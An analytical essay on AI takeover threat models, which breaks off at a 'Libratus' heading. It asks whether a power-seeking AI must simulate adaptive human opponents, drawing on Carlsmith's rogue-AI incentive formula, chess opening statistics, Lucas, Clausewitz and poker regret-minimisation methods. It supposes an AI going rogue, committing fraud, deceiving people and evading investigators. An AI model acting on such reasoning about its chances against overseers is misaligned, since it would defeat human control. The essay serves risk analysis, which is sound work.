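# Adaptive human opposition as a source of novelty in AI takeover scenarios

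## What does the argument claim?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems come to hold most of the power in the world against the intentions of the people who built and use them. Researchers often call it "loss of control". In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown, escaping from its operating environment, or misrepresenting what it can do. Carlsmith treats a takeover as the extreme case, in which AIs go rogue on such a scale, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up powerless or dead.

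This definition allows for any method of takeover. It covers a single AI with a plan, as well as many AIs with different aims that go rogue separately and keep fighting each other. It excludes power that people hand over by choice, although such a handover can make a later takeover easier. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work can more easily sabotage that security. A takeover does not seem possible yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence for several of the necessary skills but puts current capabilities below the level needed for loss of control.

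Unlike most hard tasks, a plan to seize power will face people who try to stop it. *Adaptive opposition* consists of opponents who observe what the other side does and change their behaviour in response. Each action they take for that reason is a *countermove*. For example, a bank that notices a theft changes its passwords, calls the police and warns other banks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists capabilities that could enable loss of control, including evading other actors' attempts to regain control and "theory of mind", the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. One argument about takeover includes the stronger claim that success depends on anticipating countermoves.

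### The five premises

1. People would notice a takeover attempt and respond to it.
2. Their responses would carry even a precedented opening into situations that no record covers.
3. Learned habits fail in such situations, so success requires anticipating countermoves.
4. Anticipating countermoves requires simulating what people would do under different actions.
5. A system that cannot do this would fail.

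Suppose an AI begins by stealing money through payment fraud. Fraud is a *precedented step* because banks and courts hold records of earlier attempts and how they ended, so a system that had learned from those records might have a fair idea of what works. Then the bank freezes some accounts, investigators trace the transfers to a data centre, its owner has to decide whether to cut the power, and a government that has never faced a rogue AI starts improvising. Nobody has a record of what works at that point (premise 2), so a system that only repeats past successes has nothing suitable to repeat (premise 3). It would have to work out what the investigators and officials will do if it hides, bargains or attacks (premise 4), and if it can't, they stop it (premise 5).

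These premises are worded strongly. A weaker version, in which people probably notice and habits usually do worse, is easier to believe, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a system unable to simulate people is *less likely* to succeed. That conclusion is much less reassuring if many such systems each get many attempts.

### Comfort for sceptics, and the reply

Language models are programs that learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and they run today's chatbots and AI agents. Sceptics about AI risk can add to the argument the claim that these models cannot simulate what people would do. If that claim and premises 1 to 5 are true, language models cannot take over, however fluent they are.

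Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and former AI chief at Meta, has made a claim very close to the one the sceptics need. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in an April 2026 lecture that almost no current "agentic" systems, meaning systems that act in the world, can predict the outcome of their actions. A month later, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and wrong. LeCun does not set out the five premises, and he relies at least as much on the field's long history of over-optimistic forecasts. Still, anyone who accepts the premises and believes LeCun about prediction should find it hard to believe that a language model could take over.

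This comfort is limited, though, because a system that cannot outmanoeuvre anyone can still do damage by blundering. LeCun said in the same lecture that acting without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous". The comfort also applies only to systems that do not predict the results of their actions, and LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build AI that does. Some of the most worried people agree that today's language models are not the main threat. The essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) presents the view of people who consider a 50% chance of human survival wildly optimistic, but it attributes their extra worry to future systems that would differ systematically from present language models.

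Those who reply to the sceptics can grant all five premises and attack the added claim. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that language models learn from text full of events, actions and their consequences, so they may pick up implicit knowledge of how the world responds even though nobody designed the training for that purpose. A model that has to continue the sentence "When the staff heard about the pay cut, they..." will do better with some grasp of how staff behave. Zhu presents this knowledge as a possible result of predictive training and does not measure how well it helps a model anticipate an opponent. A theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models also supports this possibility. If models do anticipate people, the sceptics' argument no longer provides reassurance, but models might still be unable to take over, because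 a takeover would require other abilities too.

Both sides of this exchange take premises 1 to 5 for granted, and they may be wrong to. If a system can handle countermoves without simulating anyone, the sceptics' comfort fails even if LeCun is entirely right about language models. It fails again if some route to power would meet no opposition in time. So each premise needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Question that tests it |
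|---|---|
| 1. People notice and respond | Must a takeover meet adaptive opposition at all? |
| 2. Responses lead beyond the record | Why does an opponent who responds make a familiar opening unfamiliar? |
| 3. Learned habits fail there | Can a trained network cope with countermoves without searching, and what happens when people study it and adapt? |
| 4. Anticipation requires simulation | How do poker programs prepare for countermoves they have never seen, and how much did looking ahead add against people in the negotiation game Diplomacy? |
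| 5. A system that cannot simulate people fails | Do results from games carry over to a contest for power? |
| The sceptics' addition: language models cannot simulate people | How well do general language models anticipate opponents? |

### What an AI would need in order to try

The five premises concern whether an AI takeover would succeed. In a second essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes three groups of conditions that would lead an AI to attempt one.

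The agency conditions are that the AI can search over plans and choose between them, its plans drive its behaviour, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers at least one rogue plan. To consider a rogue plan, the AI must understand the world well enough to see where power lies and what power would be useful for. The motivation conditions are that the AI cares about some outcome in the world, and does so over a long enough period for power to be useful. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from hacking into extra computers.

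Carlsmith spends most time on incentives. The AI compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, and the comparison turns on how content it is with behaving well (satisfaction, *S*), how much it values the power it would win (ambition, *A*), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (inhibition, *I*), how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion, *F*), and its estimate *p* of the chance of success. Carlsmith's illustration is an employee who could hack the payment system for about $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it and a life on the run afterwards. As a rough formula, simpler than Carlsmith's own picture, the AI goes rogue if

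*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Adaptive opposition affects the AI's decision mainly through *p*. With invented values of *A* = 10, *I* = 2, *F* = 10 and *S* = 1, the attempt is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds about 0.61. Opponents who are good at countermoves can therefore deter an AI as well as defeat it, provided the AI judges its chances correctly. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic writing on AI risk removes this obstacle by assumption. The superintelligence in these scenarios has a "decisive strategic advantage", an edge large enough for complete world domination, so *p* is close to 1 and fear of failure does not deter it.

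Carlsmith's view of present systems only partly supports the sceptics. A language model might write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects. But Carlsmith also thinks that existing AI agents meet several of the conditions at least weakly, including planning that drives behaviour. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue options or look far enough ahead.

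### Habit, search and what lies between

Premises 3 and 4 depend on how a system arrives at an action, and AI researchers have terms for the different ways it can do so. Someone haggling over a lamp at a flea market can serve as an example.

A buyer's *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in a given situation, such as offering half the asking price, going up by five when the seller frowns, and walking away at forty. In AI, the policy is often a neural network, and it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of picking one. An experienced buyer who names a figure without thinking is acting from *learned habit*, which means the action comes straight from a trained policy, with no comparison of possible futures at the moment of choice. A more deliberate buyer thinks, "Twenty will insult her, thirty will get me an offer of thirty-five, so thirty." This is *explicit simulation*,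 or *search*, which means working out what would follow from several possible actions and comparing the results.

To search, the buyer needs a way to predict what each move would lead to. A *world model* is information inside an agent that predicts how its surroundings would change under different actions, such as the knowledge that waiting until near closing time brings lower prices. An *opponent model* predicts how a particular opponent will behave, in this case a seller who resents low offers but always calls back a customer who walks off. The buyer could also practise at home by playing both parts repeatedly and keeping whatever works. A program does the same in *self-play*, where it improves by playing many games against copies of itself. This kind of practice takes little effort, but the practice partner always bargains like the buyer, and the woman with the lamp may bargain differently.

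*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) describes agents that act purely from habit. A "model-free" agent learns by trial and error, with no model of the world, and once trained it looks up an action for the situation it is in. Ashton and Franklin compare this to Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a person meets a familiar situation and repeats what worked. They also note that such agents succeed only where experience is easy to get. Both points favour premise 3, since nobody gets to practise a takeover thousands of times. But a neural network produces some action in any situation, including unfamiliar ones. How good that action is depends on what the new situation shares with the old ones, and only testing can settle that. Ashton and Franklin also argue that behaviour can be purposeful without planning.

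A system can also have a world model and never search with it. In Zhu's scheme, knowledge of the world can support planning at the moment of choice, generate practice that improves a policy, or work inside a policy that acts directly. This makes the word "simulating" in premise 4 ambiguous. If it means only that the system holds predictive information about people, premise 4 is close to a truism, but a sceptic cannot show that a language model lacks such information just because it runs no search. If it means explicit simulation, it is easier to check whether a system does it, but premise 4 becomes a bold claim that this is the only method that works. The sceptics need a single meaning that makes both premise 4 and their added claim true.

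### Safe without a forecast

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the bold claim is open to question. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Someone who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who knows this and plays paper. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much an opponent who knows it can gain by playing the best reply. For always playing rock, it is one point a round, the worst possible.

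A player with a milder leaning loses less. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. The natural model of this opponent assigns those moves probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Scissors beats paper 60% of the time and loses to rock 25% of the time, for an average gain of 0.35 a round. Paper would gain 0.10 and rock would lose 0.45, so scissors is the best reply and the opponent's exploitability is 0.35. But a player who always plays scissors can lose a full point a round once the opponent notices and switches to rock.

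Now let a player choose each move a third of the time, at random. Whatever the opponent does, the player wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, and the average is

⅓(+1) + ⅓(−1) + ⅓(0) = 0.

This strategy has zero exploitability. If both players use it, neither gains by changing strategy alone, which makes it an *equilibrium strategy*. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that the game has no other equilibrium. The player needs no opponent model or search, doesn't have to watch the other side, and can choose moves with an ordinary die. The game is tiny, but a player in it is safe on average from every possible countermove without predicting any of them.

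However, the die provides only safety. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) points out that the equilibrium player will neither lose nor win on average, and that such players finished in the middle of a tournament because they broke even with everybody. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used forty-three programs, most of them competition entries from the early 2000s, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Against these programs, uniform random play averaged 0.00 points a match and constant rock averaged −610, while the best program, Greenberg, averaged +288. Greenberg keeps many rival predictions of the opponent's next move, including guesses about what the opponent expects, and favours the approach that has been working. None of the forty-three won more than about four points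 a match against it, though an opponent built specially to beat it might do better.

Some of this skill at prediction extends to unfamiliar opponents. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on games among thirty of the programs and tested it on games among the rest. It predicted 55.7% of moves correctly, compared with 69.1% for the programs it had trained on and 33% for random guessing. This drop in accuracy is smaller than premise 3 would suggest, although programs written for the same contest probably share many tricks. People find it hard to play randomly, so their habits also make them partly predictable.

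An AI that only breaks even against the people trying to stop it has not taken over, so an equilibrium strategy like rolling the die would be enough only if the AI's position were already a winning one. This limits how far the die example weakens premise 4. On the other hand, the die-roller is safe because somebody checked the strategy against every possible reply once, before the first round. If countermoves can be dealt with in advance like this, a system might need no simulation when it acts. The check takes one line of arithmetic for rock-paper-scissors, but poker has far too many situations for that.

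## Why does an opponent who responds make a familiar opening unfamiliar?

The die-roller in rock-paper-scissors never faces a new situation, because every round offers the same three moves. But most contests change as they go on. In the payment fraud example, the bank can freeze the account, keep watching it or call the police, and its choice changes what the investigators and the AI can do next. According to Premise 2, such responses soon create situations that no record covers, even in a well-documented crime.

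An opponent who responds could make a familiar opening unfamiliar through three mechanisms. In *branching*, each reply allows several further replies, so the number of possible sequences multiplies. In *selection*, the opponent picks a reply because the other side has not seen it before. In *policy dependence*, records of how people behaved stop applying once those people know that someone is relying on those records. Branching would happen even if the opponent chose replies at random. Selection and policy dependence require an opponent who thinks about the other side, so they matter more to an argument about adaptive opposition.

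### Counting the sequences

Suppose that the opponent has ten plausible replies to whatever the AI does, and that the AI has a settled answer to each. There are then 10 possible sequences after one exchange, 100 after two and a billion after nine. A million recorded sequences cover at most

10⁶ / 10⁹ = 0.1%

of the possibilities after nine exchanges, and less if some of the records repeat each other. More records help only slowly, since ten times as many buy one more exchange at the same coverage.

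But this calculation treats all ten replies alike, and people are more predictable than that. A bank that notices a fraud will usually freeze the account. The AI needs to know how likely it is to stay within its records, which can be much higher than the share of conceivable sequences they cover. If each reply has a 90% chance of being familiar, the chance that a sequence is still familiar after ten exchanges is

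0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

So about 35% of attempts would still be familiar after ten exchanges, even though a million records cover at most 0.01% of the conceivable sequences of that length. That share rises to 90% if the chance per reply is 99%, and falls to 0.1% if it is 50%. The result depends almost entirely on how predictable the opponent is, so it helps to look at a contest where someone has measured this.

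### How fast chess games leave the record

In *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, Blasius and Tönjes (2007) counted how many chess games in a database of 1.4 million began with each sequence of moves. After 12 turns (six per player), the most popular 23% or so of the openings accounted for 80% of the games. Beyond about 15 turns, rarely used sequences made up the majority.

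They also derived a formula for the depth at which this change occurs:

*d* = 1 + (1 + β) ln *N*.

*N* is the number of games, ln is the natural logarithm, and β describes how often players choose continuations that very few others choose. For chess, β is close to 0 and *N* is 1.4 million, whose logarithm is about 14, so the depth is about 15 half-moves. Because the depth depends on the logarithm of *N*, a database ten times as large moves the change only 2.3 half-moves deeper. Moving it to 30 half-moves would take about 4 trillion games.

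Blasius and Tönjes also measured how predictable the players were. For a game picked at random and stopped at some point, they calculated what fraction of the games identical up to there also shared its next move. The fractions vary widely, but on the curve fitted to them, the geometric average is one half. The number of games identical to a typical game therefore falls by about half with every half-move, and a game in this database becomes unique after roughly 20 half-moves, since 2²⁰ is about a million. This figure is rough because the curve becomes unreliable when few identical games are left. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves on average, but for this purpose the players behave as though they had two. Even with so few effective choices, a typical game of 80 half-moves becomes unique about a quarter of the way through.

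*Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) reports that the popularity of openings in Go (Weiqi in Chinese) follows the same kind of distribution as in chess, and that rare sequences gain weight as the number of moves grows. *A study of memory effects in a chess database* (2015) notes that chess openings evolve continuously, so even a large database can miss what people play now if it is old.

These statistics measure how games branch. Blasius and Tönjes point out that the change at 15 half-moves comes from repeatedly dividing a finite set of games, and does not indicate that people start to play differently at that depth. Some players surely chose moves to surprise their opponents, but the statistics would look much the same if none had.

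### Opponents who choose the unfamiliar reply

In the 90% calculation, unfamiliar replies occur by chance. An opponent who knows what is on record can choose a reply that isn't, which ends the familiar part of the sequence at the first exchange, however many records the AI has. If the opponent does this only one time in five, and otherwise gives a familiar reply 90% of the time, the chance of a familiar reply falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per exchange. After ten exchanges, about 4% of sequences are still familiar, compared with 35% when unfamiliar replies occur only by chance.

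This assumes that a good unfamiliar reply exists. Chess players document the openings they consider strong, so many moves are undocumented because they are bad. A player can leave documented play on the first turn by pushing a pawn that nobody pushes, but may end up in a worse position. The situation is also new to the player who created it. Choosing an unfamiliar reply therefore helps the opponent only if the reply is sound enough and the opponent copes with the novelty better than the AI does. Shutting down a whole payment network to stop one thief would be unusual, but it might hurt the bank more than the thief.

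The opponent must also know roughly what the AI has seen. Security staff might guess that a language model has read the published manuals on handling an intrusion, and prepare a response that isn't in them. But they might not think of doing so in time.

### Records that stop working when someone relies on them

An opponent's past behavior can mislead an AI even when the opponent responds in an ordinary way. Suppose a company has quietly paid every small ransom demand it ever received. When it learns that someone's plan depends on its paying, it may start to refuse. The AI may have thousands of examples of refused ransoms, but the company's own history would still suggest that it will pay.

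*Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, criticized the way governments used economic forecasts. Forecasters estimated from past data how households and firms responded to events, then simulated their responses to a new policy. Lucas argued that people's responses come from decision rules that suit the conditions they expect. A new policy changes those conditions, so sensible people change their rules, and the relationships estimated from past data change too.

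Inflation was the most important example at the time. Many models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's explanation of the data, a seller who sees the price of her own goods rise cannot tell whether her goods have become more popular or all prices are rising. She guesses that it is partly the first, and produces more. In simplified form,

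output − normal output = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

If *k* = 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, a year of 5% inflation raises output by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5%. If the government sees this in the data and holds inflation at 5%, people come to expect 5% and the gain falls to zero. The pattern in the data was real, but it depended on people being surprised. If inflation also becomes more erratic, *k* shrinks, because sellers learn to attribute any rise in their own price to inflation.

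The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would raise firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms expect any credit to last. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects the credit to end next year will hurry to buy while it can. Lucas calculated that for a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the jump in investment would be about 4.5 times what the standard method implied. He thought a better treatment of delays would reduce this multiple somewhat.

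Lucas's argument still allows a forecaster to work out how people will respond to a policy, provided that people understand the policy and the forecaster knows how they understand it. In the example of 5% inflation, this takes a model of what people believe and want, because the old statistics no longer predict their response. This gives some support to premise 4, which says that anticipating countermoves requires simulating people.

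Lucas concluded that governments must take citizens "into their confidence" if they want to forecast what citizens will do. He saw no way to forecast the response to a policy that relies on deliberately fooling people. An AI that seeks power against people's wishes will usually have to fool them, so by his reasoning it would have no way to forecast their response.

On the other hand, people who don't know that an AI is relying on their habits have no reason to change them, so secrecy keeps the AI's records of those habits accurate until someone discovers the plan. The records may stay accurate for a while afterwards, long enough to help an AI that acts quickly, since Lucas accepted that short-term forecasts usually hold up because most people adapt slowly. But he also said that an openly temporary income tax would change people's spending habits at once. A bank's fraud department would probably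 adapt quickly too, because its job is to react.

### Clausewitz and Moltke

Soldiers thought about reacting opponents long before economists did. In *On War*, left unfinished at his death in 1831, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz lists "living reaction" among the special difficulties of any theory of war. He separates it from the difficulty of estimating how the enemy will feel and respond, and writes that reciprocal action itself "by its nature, opposes anything like a regular plan." In his view, a theory can deal only with classes of cases, and the commander has to handle the individual case by judgement and talent.

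In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, the historian Alan Beyerchen (1992) highlights Clausewitz's comparison of war to a wrestling match. Wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold alone, because each is leaning on the other. A record of what one side tends to do is therefore not enough to predict where the two will end up. Beyerchen adds that war differs from chess because opponents often try to change the rules. The chess statistics can't show the effect of such changes, because every game follows the same rules. A government facing a rogue AI could pass an emergency law or order data centres to disconnect, creating replies that were not available when the contest began.

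The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy comes from Helmuth von Moltke's *On Strategy* (1871), but the Prussian field marshal's claim was narrower. He wrote that no plan of operations extends "with any certainty" beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force, because victory or defeat changes the situation so much that no one can see past the first battle. This would be true even of an enemy who fought predictably, since a won battle and a lost one lead to different wars. Moltke's claim also allows for a reliable plan up to the first major battle and a less certain one after it. An AI might similarly get through a theft and a few skirmishes with investigators as planned, and find its plan unreliable only when a government responds in earnest.

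Clausewitz and Moltke wrote from experience of command and did not measure how often plans fail. They also wrote about human planners, and a machine might predict events further past the first battle than a field marshal could. Their observations fit premise 2 well, but we can't tell from them how many exchanges a plan would last.

### A new sequence can be a familiar kind of situation

A serious objection to this counting is that new sequences are common and cause trouble only when the situation requires something that experience does not supply. Drivers meet a new pattern of traffic every morning, and most still get to work. Blasius and Tönjes also treat two games as different if the players reached the same position by different routes. White can advance the queen's pawn first and the pawn beside it second, or the other way round, and reach an identical board. Their figures therefore exaggerate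 how soon a chess player meets an unfamiliar position. Players also recognise types of position that they have never seen in exactly that form.

Grouping similar replies greatly reduces the number of cases. Suppose that five of the ten replies are hostile, with people hunting for the AI, and that in the other five people bargain with it. After nine exchanges there are 2⁹ = 512 sequences of kinds, compared with a billion sequences of individual replies. If only the number of hostile replies matters, not their order, there are just ten situations, from no hostile replies to nine.

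| How the AI sorts the replies | Possible situations after nine exchanges | Average records for each, out of a million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten separate replies | 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Two kinds, in order | 512 | about 1,950 |
| Two kinds, ignoring order | 10 | 100,000 |

If each reply is classed as one of two kinds, a million records can cover every possible sequence of kinds up to about twenty exchanges. If nine out of ten unfamiliar replies are of a familiar kind, the chance that a reply is familiar, at least in kind, rises from 90% to 99%. Over ten exchanges, the chance that every reply is familiar in this sense rises from 35% to 90%.

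Clausewitz accepts much of the objection. In a chapter on routine, he defines method as a procedure for cases that are alike in their essential parts, based on what is most probable across all of them. He thinks armies can't do without it, since officers rarely have enough knowledge or time to treat each case afresh. He also believes that some human reactions, such as the effect of a surprise or of an attack from behind, recur regularly enough to be learned from experience. But he considers method less useful the higher the level of the decision. He compares small events to stalks in a field, which a scythe can mow without regard to the shape of each one, and the great decisions of a war to large trees, which an axeman has to fell with attention to how each trunk leans.

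His example of what goes wrong is Prussia's defeat in 1806. Several Prussian generals attacked in the oblique order, a formation that had worked for Frederick the Great decades earlier, and helped to destroy their own army. They had plenty of precedents and the battle looked familiar, but Frederick's way of fighting was out of date. The tax credits went wrong in a similar way. Temporary and permanent credits looked like the same kind of event, but they differed in what firms believed about the future, which was the difference that mattered.

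So grouping helps only if the situations in a group need the same response. Freezing an account and cutting the power to a data centre are both hostile, but an AI that responds by moving its money has dealt only with the first. A trained network might learn better groupings than a person would write down, though that depends on what it trains on. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on annotated human chess games. The networks solved chess puzzles better when the researchers sampled all positions equally than when they sampled them as often as they occur in human play. Repeating popular openings as often as people play them seems to prepare a network poorly for unusual positions. However, the puzzles had fixed solutions, and nobody was changing them to defeat the networks.

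An opponent who reacts can exploit the way the other side sorts situations into familiar types. Clausewitz mentions a rule of thumb that troops who expose themselves on purpose are probably making a false attack. An enemy who knows this rule can expose troops before a real attack, and the trick works better the more faithfully the other side applies the rule. To counter the trick, a commander has to consider what the enemy knows about the rule, or follow a different rule that does well whether the attack is real or false.

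The objection therefore weakens premise 2 most where people respond out of routine, as banks do with ordinary fraud, and the AI has very many cases to learn from. It weakens the premise much less where people have worked out how the AI classifies their behaviour. It also has little force for events with hardly any precedents, such as a government's first encounter with a rogue AI, because the AI would have no good way to tell from a few loosely similar crises which similarities matter.

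## How do poker programs prepare for countermoves they have never seen?

Poker players hide their cards, bluff, and change tactics when they notice an opponent's habits. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one, and can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* puts the number of decision points in the two-player game without betting limits at 10¹⁶¹, so no collection of past hands could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Yet programs beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017 and 2019 without training on records of human games. They practised against themselves and tracked how much better they would have done by acting differently.

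### Regret matching

The basic method is *regret matching*, which Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, credit to Hart and Mas-Colell's work in 2000. After each round, a player works out what each action would have earned and compares it with the average payoff of the strategy they used. The difference goes into a running total for that action, its *regret*:

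new regret = old regret + payoff of the action − average payoff of the strategy.

In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors from Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, makes a good example. Results involving scissors count double, so rock beats scissors for 2 points and scissors beats paper for 2, but paper beats rock for only 1. Suppose that two copies of a program play each other and both start by choosing at random. Rock would earn

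⅓(0) + ⅓(−1) + ⅓(+2) = +⅓.

Paper would earn −⅓ and scissors 0. The average payoff is 0, so these payoffs are also the first regrets. Only rock's regret is positive, so both copies play rock in the second round. Paper would have won that round, which raises its regret by one point. Each cell below gives the figures for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Round | Probabilities | What each action would earn | Regrets afterwards |
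|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | +⅓, −⅓, 0 | +⅓, −⅓, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −2 | +⅓, +⅔, −2 |
| 3 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | −⅔, +⅓, +⅔ | −⅓, +1, −1⅓ |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, +2 | −1⅓, +1, +⅔ |

In round five, both copies play paper 60% of the time and scissors 40%. The strategy for any single round is easy to beat, because each copy keeps adjusting to beat the other, but the average over all the rounds is much harder to beat. After four rounds, that average is about 42% rock, 50% paper and 8% scissors. With enough rounds, it approaches the game's equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

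The regrets also show how exploitable this average strategy is. Two identical copies always average 0 against each other, so an action's regret is the total it would have earned against everything the other copy has done. After four rounds, paper has the largest regret, 1 point, so an opponent who always played paper against the average strategy would gain 1/4 = 0.25 points a round. This gain was 0.33 after the first round and rises to 0.37 after the fifth, but it eventually shrinks towards zero because regret matching prevents the totals from growing as fast as the number of rounds.

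The program discovers countermoves by losing to them in practice games against a copy of itself, and these losses use up only computing time. Neither copy predicts the other's next move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a copy starts to play paper because paper would have beaten the rock its opponent played in the previous round.

### From one choice to a whole game

In a poker hand, players make several decisions in a row without seeing each other's cards. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione extended the idea to such games with *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program keeps separate regrets for each *information set*, which is everything a player knows when making a decision: their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. It weights each action's regret by how often chance and the other players would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach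 it. Zinkevich and his colleagues showed that reducing these regrets reduces the strategy's overall regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy therefore approaches an equilibrium, as in the small example. The method solved simplified versions of poker with up to 10¹² states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes a faster version that samples hands. The program deals a hand to copies of itself and picks one copy as the learner. Whenever the learner has to act, the program tries every legal action and follows each one to the end of the hand. When another copy has to act, the program draws one action at random from that copy's current strategy. It then updates the learner's regrets, picks a different learner and deals again. The program can follow actions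 the learner would not have taken because it knows every copy's strategy and can work out how the hand would have gone.

Bluffing emerges from this process without anyone programming it. Kuhn poker, a miniature version of the game, has three cards (jack, queen and king). Two players put in one chip each, receive one card each, and may bet one more chip. Suppose the first player starts by betting with every jack and every king. A second player who holds the queen loses 1 chip by folding to a bet. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of 0, so the regret for calling rises and the second player starts to call with the queen. Bluffing with the jack then loses 2 chips, while passing loses only 1, so the first player stops bluffing. Once the first player bets only with a king, the second player does better to fold the queen. That makes bluffing profitable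 again, and the cycle repeats.

On average, the two sides settle where calling and folding cost the queen the same. If *q* is the share of bets that are bluffs with a jack, this requires

*q*(+2) + (1 − *q*)(−2) = −1, so *q* = ¼.

In the equilibria that *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists for this game, the first player bets three times as often with a king as with a jack. A player who has learned these frequencies doesn't have to guess whether a particular opponent likes to call, because the opponent gains nothing by switching between calling and folding.

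The program runs the "what if I had acted otherwise" simulation during training to produce a *blueprint*, a policy for the whole game that it can look up during play. Full no-limit hold'em is too large for this, so programmers first shrink it by treating similar hands and similar bets as the same. The blueprint of Libratus, the program that won in 2017, sorts 2.4 billion possible hands in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. Pluribus, the 2019 program, considers between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Even so, more than a third of the 665 million betting sequences in its simplified game never came up in training.

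This is the same kind of grouping that makes a new sequence of events look familiar, and an opponent can exploit it in the same way. If the blueprint covers only bets of $100 and $200, an opponent can bet $150, and the right response may differ considerably from the response to either. To handle such bets well, the program has to compute part of its strategy during the hand.

### Why ordinary lookahead fails

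Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead, then score each position at the edge of the search by estimating how the game would end if both sides played well from there. Brown and Sandholm call this kind of search "fundamentally broken" for games with hidden information, and the variant of rock-paper-scissors shows why.

Suppose that the first player chooses secretly and the second player then responds without knowing the choice. The first player looks one move ahead, and scores the resulting positions on the assumption that the second player will use the equilibrium strategy of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors:

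rock: 0.4(0) + 0.4(−1) + 0.2(+2) = 0

paper: 0.4(+1) + 0.4(0) + 0.2(−2) = 0

scissors: 0.4(−2) + 0.4(+2) + 0.2(0) = 0.

Rock, paper and scissors all score 0, so "always rock" looks as safe as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices will switch to paper and win a point every round. The search fails because it assumes the opponent never changes strategy, though its scores would be correct if that were true. In chess, the second player sees each move before replying, so a position's score already includes the best reply.

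The failure doesn't always occur. In experiments, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that a player with limited lookahead often does as well as possible when it knows the equilibrium values. They also proved that knowing these values isn't enough in general.

Brown and colleagues address this by letting the simulated opponent choose among several *continuation strategies* for the rest of the game at the point where the program's search stops, rather than assuming the opponent will play on in a single way. The opponent must make the same choice in all states that look the same to them. Without this rule, they could base their choice on the program's hidden choice and always win.

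In the example, let the opponent choose between always rock, always paper and always scissors. If the first player plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the three choices leave the first player with

*p* − 2*s*,  2*s* − *r*,  and  2*r* − 2*p*.

The opponent will pick whichever of the three values is lowest. "Always rock" now scores −1, because the opponent picks paper. The first player does best by making all three values zero, which requires *r* = *p* = 2*s*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the search arrives at 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, which is the equilibrium.

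The list of continuation strategies has to include the replies that would beat the program's strategy. If the opponent could choose only between the equilibrium strategy and always paper, "always scissors" would look safe, even though an opponent who plays rock beats it by 2 points a round. Brown and colleagues prove that a large enough set of strategies leads to an equilibrium of the full game. For hold'em, they needed only ten in the first betting round and four in the second. The opponent picks separately at each information set on the edge of the search, so ten strategies and 100 such sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Their program beat two earlier leading programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

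In this kind of search, the program looks for a plan against which the opponent would gain nothing by making any of the listed changes of strategy. It can therefore prepare for a change without predicting which one the opponent will choose.

### Libratus

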